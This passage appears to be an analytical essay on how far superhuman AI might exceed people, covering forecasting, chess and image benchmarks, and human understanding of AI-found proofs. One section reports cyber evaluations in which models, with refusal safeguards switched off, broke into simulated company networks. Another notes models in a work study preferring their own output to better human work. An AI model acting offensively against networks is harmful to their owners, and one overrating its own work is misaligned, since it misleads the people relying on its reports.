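Suppose two notes out of a million would solve a problem if somebody read them together. There are about 500 billion pairs. At one pair a second, a person could take 16,000 years to find the right one, while a mind a million times as fast would take at most six days. If the solution requires three notes, even the fast mind could take 5,300 years. Researchers do much better because they ignore most combinations, but they may also ignore the right one. A mind that could hold all the notes in memory at once might notice the connection without searching for it.

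Some patterns can be found only by looking at everything together. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of 20 switches are up. If somebody sets the switches at random, knowing the positions of any 19 doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on. A person who studied records of the lamp and four switches at a time could go through all 4,845 groups of four without finding a pattern.

Yet a person who knows the rule can apply it with almost no memory, by going along the row and tracking whether the count so far is odd or even. Notes may therefore substitute better for working memory when people use an idea than when they try to discover it. But experiments can help with discovery, since anyone who could flip the switches would soon notice that every flip changes the lamp.

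### Is a large difference in degree enough?

In practice, it may not matter whether two minds differ in degree or in kind. Soldiers who had never heard of gunpowder could lose a castle to attackers who had it but were no cleverer. Similarly, an AI that knew every science and could work on a million tasks at once might make discoveries long before anyone else, even if a person could eventually follow each step. This argument helps if the question is who would win a conflict or find a cure first, but it doesn't tell us whether people would ever find the cure by themselves.

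Nobody has a complete list of the basic operations of thought, so we can't be sure that a superintelligence would add none. This is a problem for the argument that a mind with more speed and memory would only do the same kind of thinking with better tools, just as a crane does the same lifting as an arm.

Better equipment can also change what is possible. A crane can lift a 50-tonne beam to the top of a tower, but no number of people could do this with their bare hands, because not enough of them could get hold of the beam at once. Similarly, a problem that has to fit into one working memory may be beyond any number of people whose working memories are too small to hold it.

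### Is there a ceiling near human performance?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that most tasks leave much room to improve on human performance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. They accept that chess programs are far better than people but think few real tasks depend so much on fast calculation. In slides for a talk, Narayanan distinguishes limits on computation, as in chess, from limits on knowledge, as in medical research, and intrinsic limits, as in writing.

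*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that comparing AI with "people working with AI" credits people with every improvement in AI. It says that human partners have been useless in chess since about 2013. It adds that predicting protein structures doesn't depend on speed in the way chess does, yet an AI system far outperformed people at it. The first objection is strong, because a person who only passes on a machine's moves isn't doing any of the thinking.

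Narayanan and Kapoor also make the testable predictions that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that these tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error from chance that no amount of skill can remove.

For forecasts, the Brier score makes this idea precise. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a probability *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

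*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part is the irreducible error, which even a perfect forecast would have. For an event with an 80% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.17 on average, and 0.16 of that is irreducible because a forecast of 80% would still score 0.16. But the irreducible error depends on what the forecaster can know. Someone with better polls might see that the chance was really 95%, which would lower the irreducible error to less than 0.05. Human forecasters could therefore be close to the best possible with what they know and still be far from what a better-informed mind could do.

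In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. One system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-platform questions, many of which require judgement about one-off events. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch objects that the superforecasters made their predictions two years before the AI systems did and answered completely different questions. The institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

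The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI directly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Using more bots didn't help in 2026, since a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

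Individual results are similar. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in a recent Metaculus Cup and an AI came third. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that a bot was leading the summer cup by 20 August. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting AI, but a year earlier he wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

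So Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting still holds, but only just. A tie in 2026 can't show that there is a ceiling, because AI's scores would also pass through the human level if AI were about to overtake people. Several more years of ties despite much better models would be good evidence for a ceiling.

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tries to estimate how much better forecasting could get. A 2010 study found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films, but he argues that sport is a bad guide because leagues use salary caps and other rules to keep games hard to predict. On his scale, random guessing scores −20, professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. Three rough analogies, one of them with chess, suggest that AI could score at most 56, 65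 or 85.

These scores correspond to fairly small improvements. If a prediction market gave a 50% chance to something that was going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people, but we can't learn from his analogies how much of world politics is due to chance.

Even a small advantage can add up. Someone who wins 54% of even bets could easily be behind after 100 of them. After 10,000, they would expect to have won 800 more bets than they lost and would almost certainly be ahead.

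There is less evidence about persuasion. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-to-one debates. But people usually lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the study doesn't test whether AI can persuade them to act against their own interests.

### When the weaker mind never gets there

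A mind a million times as fast as a person does two years of human work in about a minute, 114 years in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. A patient person could therefore do anything that takes it less than a few minutes. No individual could finish a task that takes it a day, but a large team might if the work can be split. People would have the most trouble matching it when the work is a long chain of steps, or when somebody has to consider many parts at once.

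A small difference in reliability can become a large one over a long argument. Someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, while someone who gets each step right 99% of the time has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. But if the less reliable thinker can check the work after every ten steps and redo any group that contains a mistake, the argument takes only about 1,100 steps on average, not counting the checks. A small difference in reliability therefore matters this much only when nobody can find the mistakes along the way.

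The weaker mind also has to be unable to find a shortcut or build a tool to do the same job. People are much better than dogs at finding shortcuts and building tools, so the dog example probably exaggerates how helpless people would be. But people could have some chance of finding an idea and still be very unlikely ever to find it. If each of ten million researchers had a one in a trillion chance of finding it each year, they would need 100,000 years on average. A mind with a one in ten chance each year would need about ten years on average. The two would differ only in degree, yet a human civilisation that kept trying for 10,000 years would have less than a 10% chance of success.

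## Where do humans stand on the scale of possible ability?

How far a more capable mind could surpass people depends partly on how much room there is above human ability. In everyday life, intelligence seems to run from very slow people to Albert Einstein. In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together near the left-hand end, and minds such as a Jupiter-sized computer far to the right. Some people infer from this picture that a steadily improving AI would pass through human level almost at once, going from obviously stupid to far beyond everyone.

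### Similar brains, different abilities

Yudkowsky places the least and most able humans close together on the scale because their brains have the same parts with only small differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

The two may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky measures distance by how much the designs of two brains differ, but one could also measure it by what each mind can do, or by how much work it would take to build each one. Two minds can be close on one of these measures and far apart on another, just as two copies of a program can differ by a single character and yet one runs while the other crashes.

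The human range looks wide when measured by performance. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the worst. In one year of the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a forum discussion, adds that for many tasks the typical practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best. But some of these differences come from practice and motivation, as AI Impacts accepts, and none of them shows how far above the best humans ability could go.

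Similar brains also need not be similarly hard to build. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which can barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. A mechanic might fix one of those in an afternoon, but an inventor whose first car had just reached the same speed could be two centuries away from a rocket car. Similarly, harmful mutations could make some people less able than others without making the design of a brain any simpler. A dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, but machines that could think no better than the dead were not close to matching the living.

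### Are humans near the minimum?

Bostrom suggests that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. Evolution usually changes abilities slowly, so the first species intelligent enough to do so would have been only slightly above the minimum. Our ancestors spent millions of years with somewhat less ability and never built a city. *Homo sapiens* took less than 300,000 years to start farming, which is a short time for evolution.

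The timing of farming doesn't clearly show whether humans were close to the minimum ability needed for technological progress or well above it. After more than 200,000 years without farming, people on several continents took it up within a few thousand years of each other, once the last Ice Age had ended. A warmer and steadier climate explains this better than a change in everyone's brains at about the same time. If climate was the obstacle, people might have been well above the minimum for a long time. But the long wait also fits humans being close to the minimum, because a population that gains techniques only slightly faster than it loses them would progress very slowly.

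Even if humans have only the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation, we can't infer the maximum possible from that. Suppose a mine owner buys the weakest pump that will keep the mine dry. In a shallow mine, that pump might be 1% efficient, while a very deep mine might need one that is 90% efficient. If we know only that the pump is just good enough, we can't tell how much better pumps could get. Similarly, starting a civilisation could take a tiny fraction of the greatest possible intelligence or most of it.

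There are better reasons to think that minds could be more capable than ours. Yudkowsky points out that human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over shares of the meat, and that people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. It would be a strange coincidence if such a brain were also about the best possible at physics. The brain also has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither limit applies to a data centre. Better minds are therefore likely to be possible, but these arguments don't establish how much better they could be.

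### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied how quickly machines have gone from the bottom to the top of the human range at various tasks. For each task, its researchers looked for the year a program first performed as well as a human beginner and the year one first matched or beat the best humans.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
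|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 |
| Recognising images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Chess has the most detailed record, because players have Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the highest human rating ever at 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts therefore dates the crossing of the top human level to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902 and Kasparov had the highest human rating, 2,851.

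On this scale, the best humans are a long way from beginners. By July 2020 the top program was rated 3,558, so Carlsen's record was about three quarters of the way from a beginner to the best machine. This is very different from Yudkowsky's diagram, but Elo points measure results between players rather than differences between brains. The early data are also poor, since the rating for 1957 comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

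Image recognition fits his diagram much better. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes a test in which a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. Programs took at least 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to pass a trained one. In 2012 the best program was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with a median of 19% for five people who tried the test casually. By 2015 the best program was wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the better of two trained people.

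Part of the contrast comes from how much people practice each task. Millions of people play chess and a few devote their lives to it, so the best are extremely good. Nobody sorts photographs into a thousand categories professionally. If millions of people competed at it from childhood, the human range would probably be wider and machines would have taken longer to cross it.

The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on where it starts. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, looks at programs that detect eye damage from diabetes in photographs. The earliest program she found, from 1996, caught 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes, while specialists averaged 82% and 95%. That program was already close to expert level, and Google's programs matched a group of eight specialists in 2016. Johnson says the crossing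 took around ten years, but her dates are 20 years apart.

The finishing point can be just as uncertain. Korzekwa (2020) bases the date for StarCraft on a win by Google DeepMind's AlphaStar against a strong professional who was not the best in the world. The result also depends on whether the program may give commands faster than a person can. In draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the program Chinook never beat Marion Tinsley but became champion in 1994 when he withdrew with cancer after six draws. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a follow-up project, found that researchers test some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed beginners.

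Methods and computing power also arrived at different times. Programmers began writing chess programs when computers were extremely weak, so the programs spent decades in the human range while the machines improved. Image recognition programs crossed that range just as researchers learned to train large neural networks on graphics chips.

How widely people vary may also depend on the task. One theory in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) is that people vary little at things their brains evolved to do, such as recognising objects, and vary widely at things like chess or arithmetic, which use their brains in unusual ways. This would explain why the range for images was narrow. The theory also predicts a narrow range for driving, which depends heavily on recognising and avoiding objects. But in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to be stuck somewhere between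 the worst and best human drivers, and although driverless taxis have since gone into commercial service, the cars took years to get through that range.

### Breaking into networks in 2026

Machines have crossed much of the human range in hacking far more quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the best models could barely complete beginner tasks in 2024, and that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level tasks.

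Those tasks test single skills, so the AI Security Institute also built a simulated company network for models to break into and take over. This takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. The institute later reported that a newer version of the same model finished in six of ten and also solved a second network that no earlier model had solved.

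Both networks had weak defences. In December 2026, AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a much harder network, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

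The conditions helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. The change from no successes to complete success may also exaggerate the underlying improvement, because small gains in reliability compound over a long attack. In a 32-step attack, increasing the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from about 3% to 72%.

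These results also don't show that AI has passed the best human hackers, because they don't include a team of experts attacking the same network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found clearer limits in tests on real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, perhaps by chance or perhaps because tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for a machine.

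### The same models at an ordinary job

Models that can break into a hardened network still fall short at some ordinary office work. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, has been testing models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results by hand as it would a colleague's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

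The shortfall may not last long. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round that October, in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 65% each. If the two rounds are comparable, Claude gained 17 points from one version to the next.

Hong and colleagues explain why models can beat people on many standard tests and still do worse at a job. Test designers often choose questions that distinguish new models from old ones rather than models from people, and they prefer questions that are easy to mark. Some developers also train models for particular tests. An employee has to work out what matters in a messy situation, which is harder to test.

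### Is there a single scale?

A single score can hide large differences between models too. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came first on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, with 166, while Fable 5.1 scored 164. But in software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, are roughly level on the index but 17 points apart on the staff tasks.

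Any overall ranking therefore depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 50 in planning, and another scores 60 and 75. The first system ranks higher only if mathematics makes up more than about 45% of the total score, and nothing about intelligence determines what that percentage should be.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) conclude from this kind of problem that there is no single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. Because people are good at achieving only some of the great many possible goals, and only in some environments, Chilson and Schwitzgebel object, as LeCun does, to treating humans as the standard for generality.

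The two philosophers call AI a "strange" intelligence because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider. She considers even chatbots savants because, although they can do many more kinds of task than a chess program, they are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. She warns that anyone who waits for AI to resemble a normal person before taking superintelligence seriously may wait too long, because a system could go from savant to superintelligence without having a human mix of abilities.

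Strange intelligence makes both failures and successes harder to interpret. An image program might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this mistake doesn't show a lack of intelligence any more than falling for an optical illusion does. We can also infer less from a machine's high IQ score than from a person's. People who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on others, but we can't assume that machines do.

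This is a good argument against placing humans and AI on one line, but some systems can be ranked without one. If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. In Irregular's tests on real systems, GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every level of difficulty where either solved anything, so it ranks higher on those tests. Humans and current AI can't be ranked this way because each is better at something. But a machine that was better than people at everything would be superhuman under any weighting, even if no earlier machine had been exactly "human-level". Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a machine is likely while AI and brains work so differently.

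### Naming the ability that matters

Asking whether AI has a particular ability is usually more useful than asking whether it has reached human level. Someone who protects a power station needs to know whether AI can break into its network, even if the AI is bad at graphic design. A laboratory might want to know whether AI can speed up its research, which could happen long before AI can do every part of it. Whether a machine deserves moral consideration is a separate question, since most people think that animals deserve it even though they lack many human intellectual abilities.

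A machine also does not always need the abilities that people use for a task. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat one of the best Go programs in 14 of 15 games by slowly surrounding its stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. A human beginner could learn to spot this trick. The program lacked that skill but had still become stronger than professionals because it was so good at other parts of the game. Similarly, an AI with poor judgement about which ideas to pursue might make up for it by trying thousands of them.

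"Human-level" is still convenient shorthand when the details don't matter. The replacement point does depend on people, since it is defined by the work of human researchers, but reaching it requires only the abilities that research needs.

### Is human level a natural stopping place?

Chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, when they passed the best humans, and about 47 a year over the next 14 years. If human level were a natural limit, their progress should have slowed as they reached it. In 2026, AI systems also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so the best human performance isn't the limit in mathematics either.

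Some tasks do have a ceiling, and it can be close to the best human performance. In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw, so no program can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. Tinsley was so good that there was little room to play better than he did. That limit comes from the rules of draughts and would be the same for any mind.

Training on human work could create a different sort of ceiling. A program that only learns to predict which move a strong player would make is not trained to find a better one. In October 2017, Google DeepMind announced a version of its Go program AlphaGo that had learned only by playing against itself. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. Superhuman play evidently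 did not require human games, but Go has clear rules and a definite winner, so the program could learn which moves worked from the results of its own games.

Copying people can also produce something better than any one of them. Suppose three doctors each diagnose an eye correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority will be right 97.2% of the time, and a program that learns to match the majority can beat all three. But it can't learn to avoid mistakes that most doctors share. If the test also uses the doctors' opinion as the right answer, a program that noticed a disease they had all missed would lose marks for it. Its scores could then level off near those of the best humans even if the program was still improving.

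Human training is most likely to limit a model's ability on tasks where checking the answer requires human judgement. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but not whether a research plan is interesting. Several of Epoch AI's staff tasks require this kind of judgement. Models still perform below the standard for employees on them, so their scores can't yet show whether progress will stop at that standard.

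## Can people understand what machines discover first?

If a superhuman mind differed from ours in kind, people should be unable to understand some of its discoveries even after a good explanation, just as a chimpanzee could not learn chemistry from any teacher. Machines are now better than people at many board games and parts of mathematics, so there are some early cases to test this on.

Understanding a result can mean being able to check it, to follow why it is true, or to find it oneself. Anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 by doing the multiplication. To follow why 8,051 has these factors, it helps to notice that it equals 90² − 7², and that a difference of two squares always factors in the same way, here into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Most people could follow this in a few minutes, but many of them would never have thought of it. So a person can check a result without following why it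 is true, and can follow one they could not have found. Cognitive closure, in which a mind's make-up prevents it from ever grasping an idea, would show up as a failure to follow.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far better at chess than any person by playing only against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

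AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a "concept" as a pattern in these numbers associated with a particular kind of plan. They kept a concept only if it contained something found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and another program could learn it from examples. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept and made them into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

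Each grandmaster first tried puzzles on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
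| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The players' combined score rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, a big improvement from a few examples with no explanation in words. The test was also fairly demanding, since they had to find AlphaZero's move in positions they had never seen.

But the study had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have only learned to expect strange moves. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle. However, the scoring may miss some learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

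In one concept, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop that it will soon have to retreat. The attack provokes a pawn move that weakens the enemy king, which lets AlphaZero sacrifice its queen later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster solved a puzzle on it before the lesson but missed one afterwards. Schut and colleagues think this player didn't learn the concept, and that teaching it may take more examples.

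The way the researchers selected concepts also made success more likely. They discarded any that another program couldn't learn, and their method could find only concepts that the network stores in a fairly simple form. If AlphaZero has concepts that no person could learn, this study may well have left them out.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Shin and colleagues, examines a much larger sample of more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of each move by comparing it with the move the program would have played. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became more closely associated with good decisions.

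This is good evidence that people can use what the programs found, but weaker evidence that they understand it. A professional who memorises a program's opening will score well on those moves without necessarily knowing why they work. The study also compares different periods, so better training or stronger competition could explain part of the change. The programs still beat everyone, so people seem able to learn individual ideas from a machine without getting anywhere near its overall strength.

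### An example that people could explain in a day

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. It says that if slightly different inputs give different outputs wherever you start, then no two inputs anywhere give the same output, so you can always work backwards from the output to the input.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the AI model Claude Fable. It fits on three lines. A short calculation confirms that the map meets the conjecture's condition, and some arithmetic then confirms that the inputs (0, 0, −¼), (1, −3⁄2, 13⁄2) and (−1, 3⁄2, 13⁄2) all give the output (−¼, 0, 0). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and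 de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program.

None of this explains why the example works. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao says the example looks like "a massive miracle". For a typical map of this size to meet the condition, about 1,300 coefficients would all have to cancel out, and there are far fewer numbers to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would be unlikely to find such an example.

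Yet he posted his explanation only a day after the announcement, building on a geometric account that was already available. It starts with multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one. For example,

(*x* − 1) × (*x*² − 5*x* + 6) = (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

Any of the product's three factors could have been the linear expression, so three different pairs give the same output. But if you know that the linear expression was close to *x* − 1, only one pair is possible. The map is therefore almost a counterexample, because it can't be reversed overall but can be reversed near any starting point, provided the two expressions never share a root.

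The last step is to reduce the problem to three variables. Tao verifies with algebra that one particular choice works, but he writes that he doesn't have "a completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. So even the result that people understand best includes a step that one of the world's leading mathematicians can check more easily than he can explain.

### Rewriting a machine's proof

People can also improve on a machine's argument. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Standard methods take about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could take substantially fewer. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places on a map, which takes about *n*³ steps for *n* places with standard methods. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published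 a paper that refutes both assumptions by reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

For a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% less than *n*². But nobody can reliably simplify and strengthen a proof without following it, so this case counts against the idea that people can't understand machine proofs.

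The Unique Games Conjecture looks less encouraging. One of its consequences concerns dividing people between two rooms to separate as many pairs of enemies as possible. A fast method is guaranteed to separate at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division would. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, among 372 results in mathematics and related fields.

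The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture for years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent Aaronson, her husband, on the evening of the release. She said the proof invents a completely new way of encoding information, which she called "some alien craziness", and that the paper was impossible to read without help from AI. She also thought there was "a lot for us to learn from the aliens". Aaronson added that apparently almost none of the 372 results had yet been understood by any human.

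Moshkovitz's remarks are a first reaction, made less than a day after she got the paper, and they mix two complaints, that the construction is strange and that the paper is badly written. When she asked an AI model for a clear statement of what one component does, it assembled one from claims scattered throughout the paper. A competent author would have put that statement in one place. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complains that OpenAI spread its results over 719 documents without properly crediting earlier ideas. She thinks anyone who proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited students, professors and amateurs to help rewrite the papers. If the rewritten versions are easy to follow, the problem was mostly bad writing.

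### How far have people understood the Riemann proof?

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual formula overestimates this by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at a million can't be more than about 550, and this limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 as a statement about where a certain function equals zero.

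On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language, with no explanation for human readers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that his checks finished the next day without errors, including one with a second, independently written program.

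Checking a proof written in Lean takes more than running a program. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians care about, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. People who could not have followed the proof answered all four within about a day.

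People have taken longer to follow the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into stages. The first is a very hard estimate showing that a certain sum over the primes stays below a limit across long stretches of numbers. The second shows that the sum would exceed that limit if one of Riemann's zeros lay to the right of the line where he expected it. The third uses a symmetry to rule out zeros on the left as well. The guide describes the last two stages as well understood, so nearly all of the difficulty is in the estimate.

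Rubinstein wrote a 265-page account for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November, the account had reduced the estimate to thirteen simpler statements but hadn't proved any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a shorter derivation on 2 December, but it also didn't derive the key bound from arithmetic. Twelve days after the announcement, people could follow the outline of the proof, but these accounts still relied on Lean for the hardest part.

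The proof has also been shortened. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The length of a machine's first proof is evidently a poor guide to how complicated the underlying idea is. But a shorter proof isn't always clearer, and the edition Sernau's team made for people to read is about four times as long as the compact one.

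### Where checking and following come apart

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish a "logical" proof, which a machine can check, from an "intelligible" one, whose ideas people can grasp and reuse. They say the two used to go together because no mathematician could write an enormously complicated logical proof without understanding its main ideas. AI can produce a logical proof without giving people an intelligible one.

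The proof a computer checks and the proof people read can even be different arguments. Torres describes a paper on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the paper, the proof that OpenAI checked in Lean doesn't correspond to the one it wrote for people. A reader could therefore follow the written proof without following the argument the computer checked.

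STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 to require that every submission include a video in which an author explains the work. The committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. If a computer can check a proof, nobody needs a video to find out whether it is correct, so the rule suggests that understanding proofs has become harder than checking them. The video is an imperfect test of understanding, because an author could read out a script that an AI wrote.

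People can understand an idea even if they needed an AI's help to learn it, just as a student can understand calculus after learning it from a teacher. Whether they can later use the idea without having the AI think for them is a better test of understanding than whether they can repeat the argument. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new proofs could do all sorts of new things with them.

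### Could people have found these results?

People tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. That makes it reasonable to think they might have needed many more, but it can't show that they would never have succeeded.

Some machine results are close to what people were already trying. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, discusses another AI-assisted proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster. The proof follows one of the routes experts expected, building an approximate solution on a computer and then proving that an exact one lies nearby. For a related result in September, Buckmaster explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone. Tao (2026) then described the strategy in a few sentences on Mastodon and credited its general approach to two human mathematicians.

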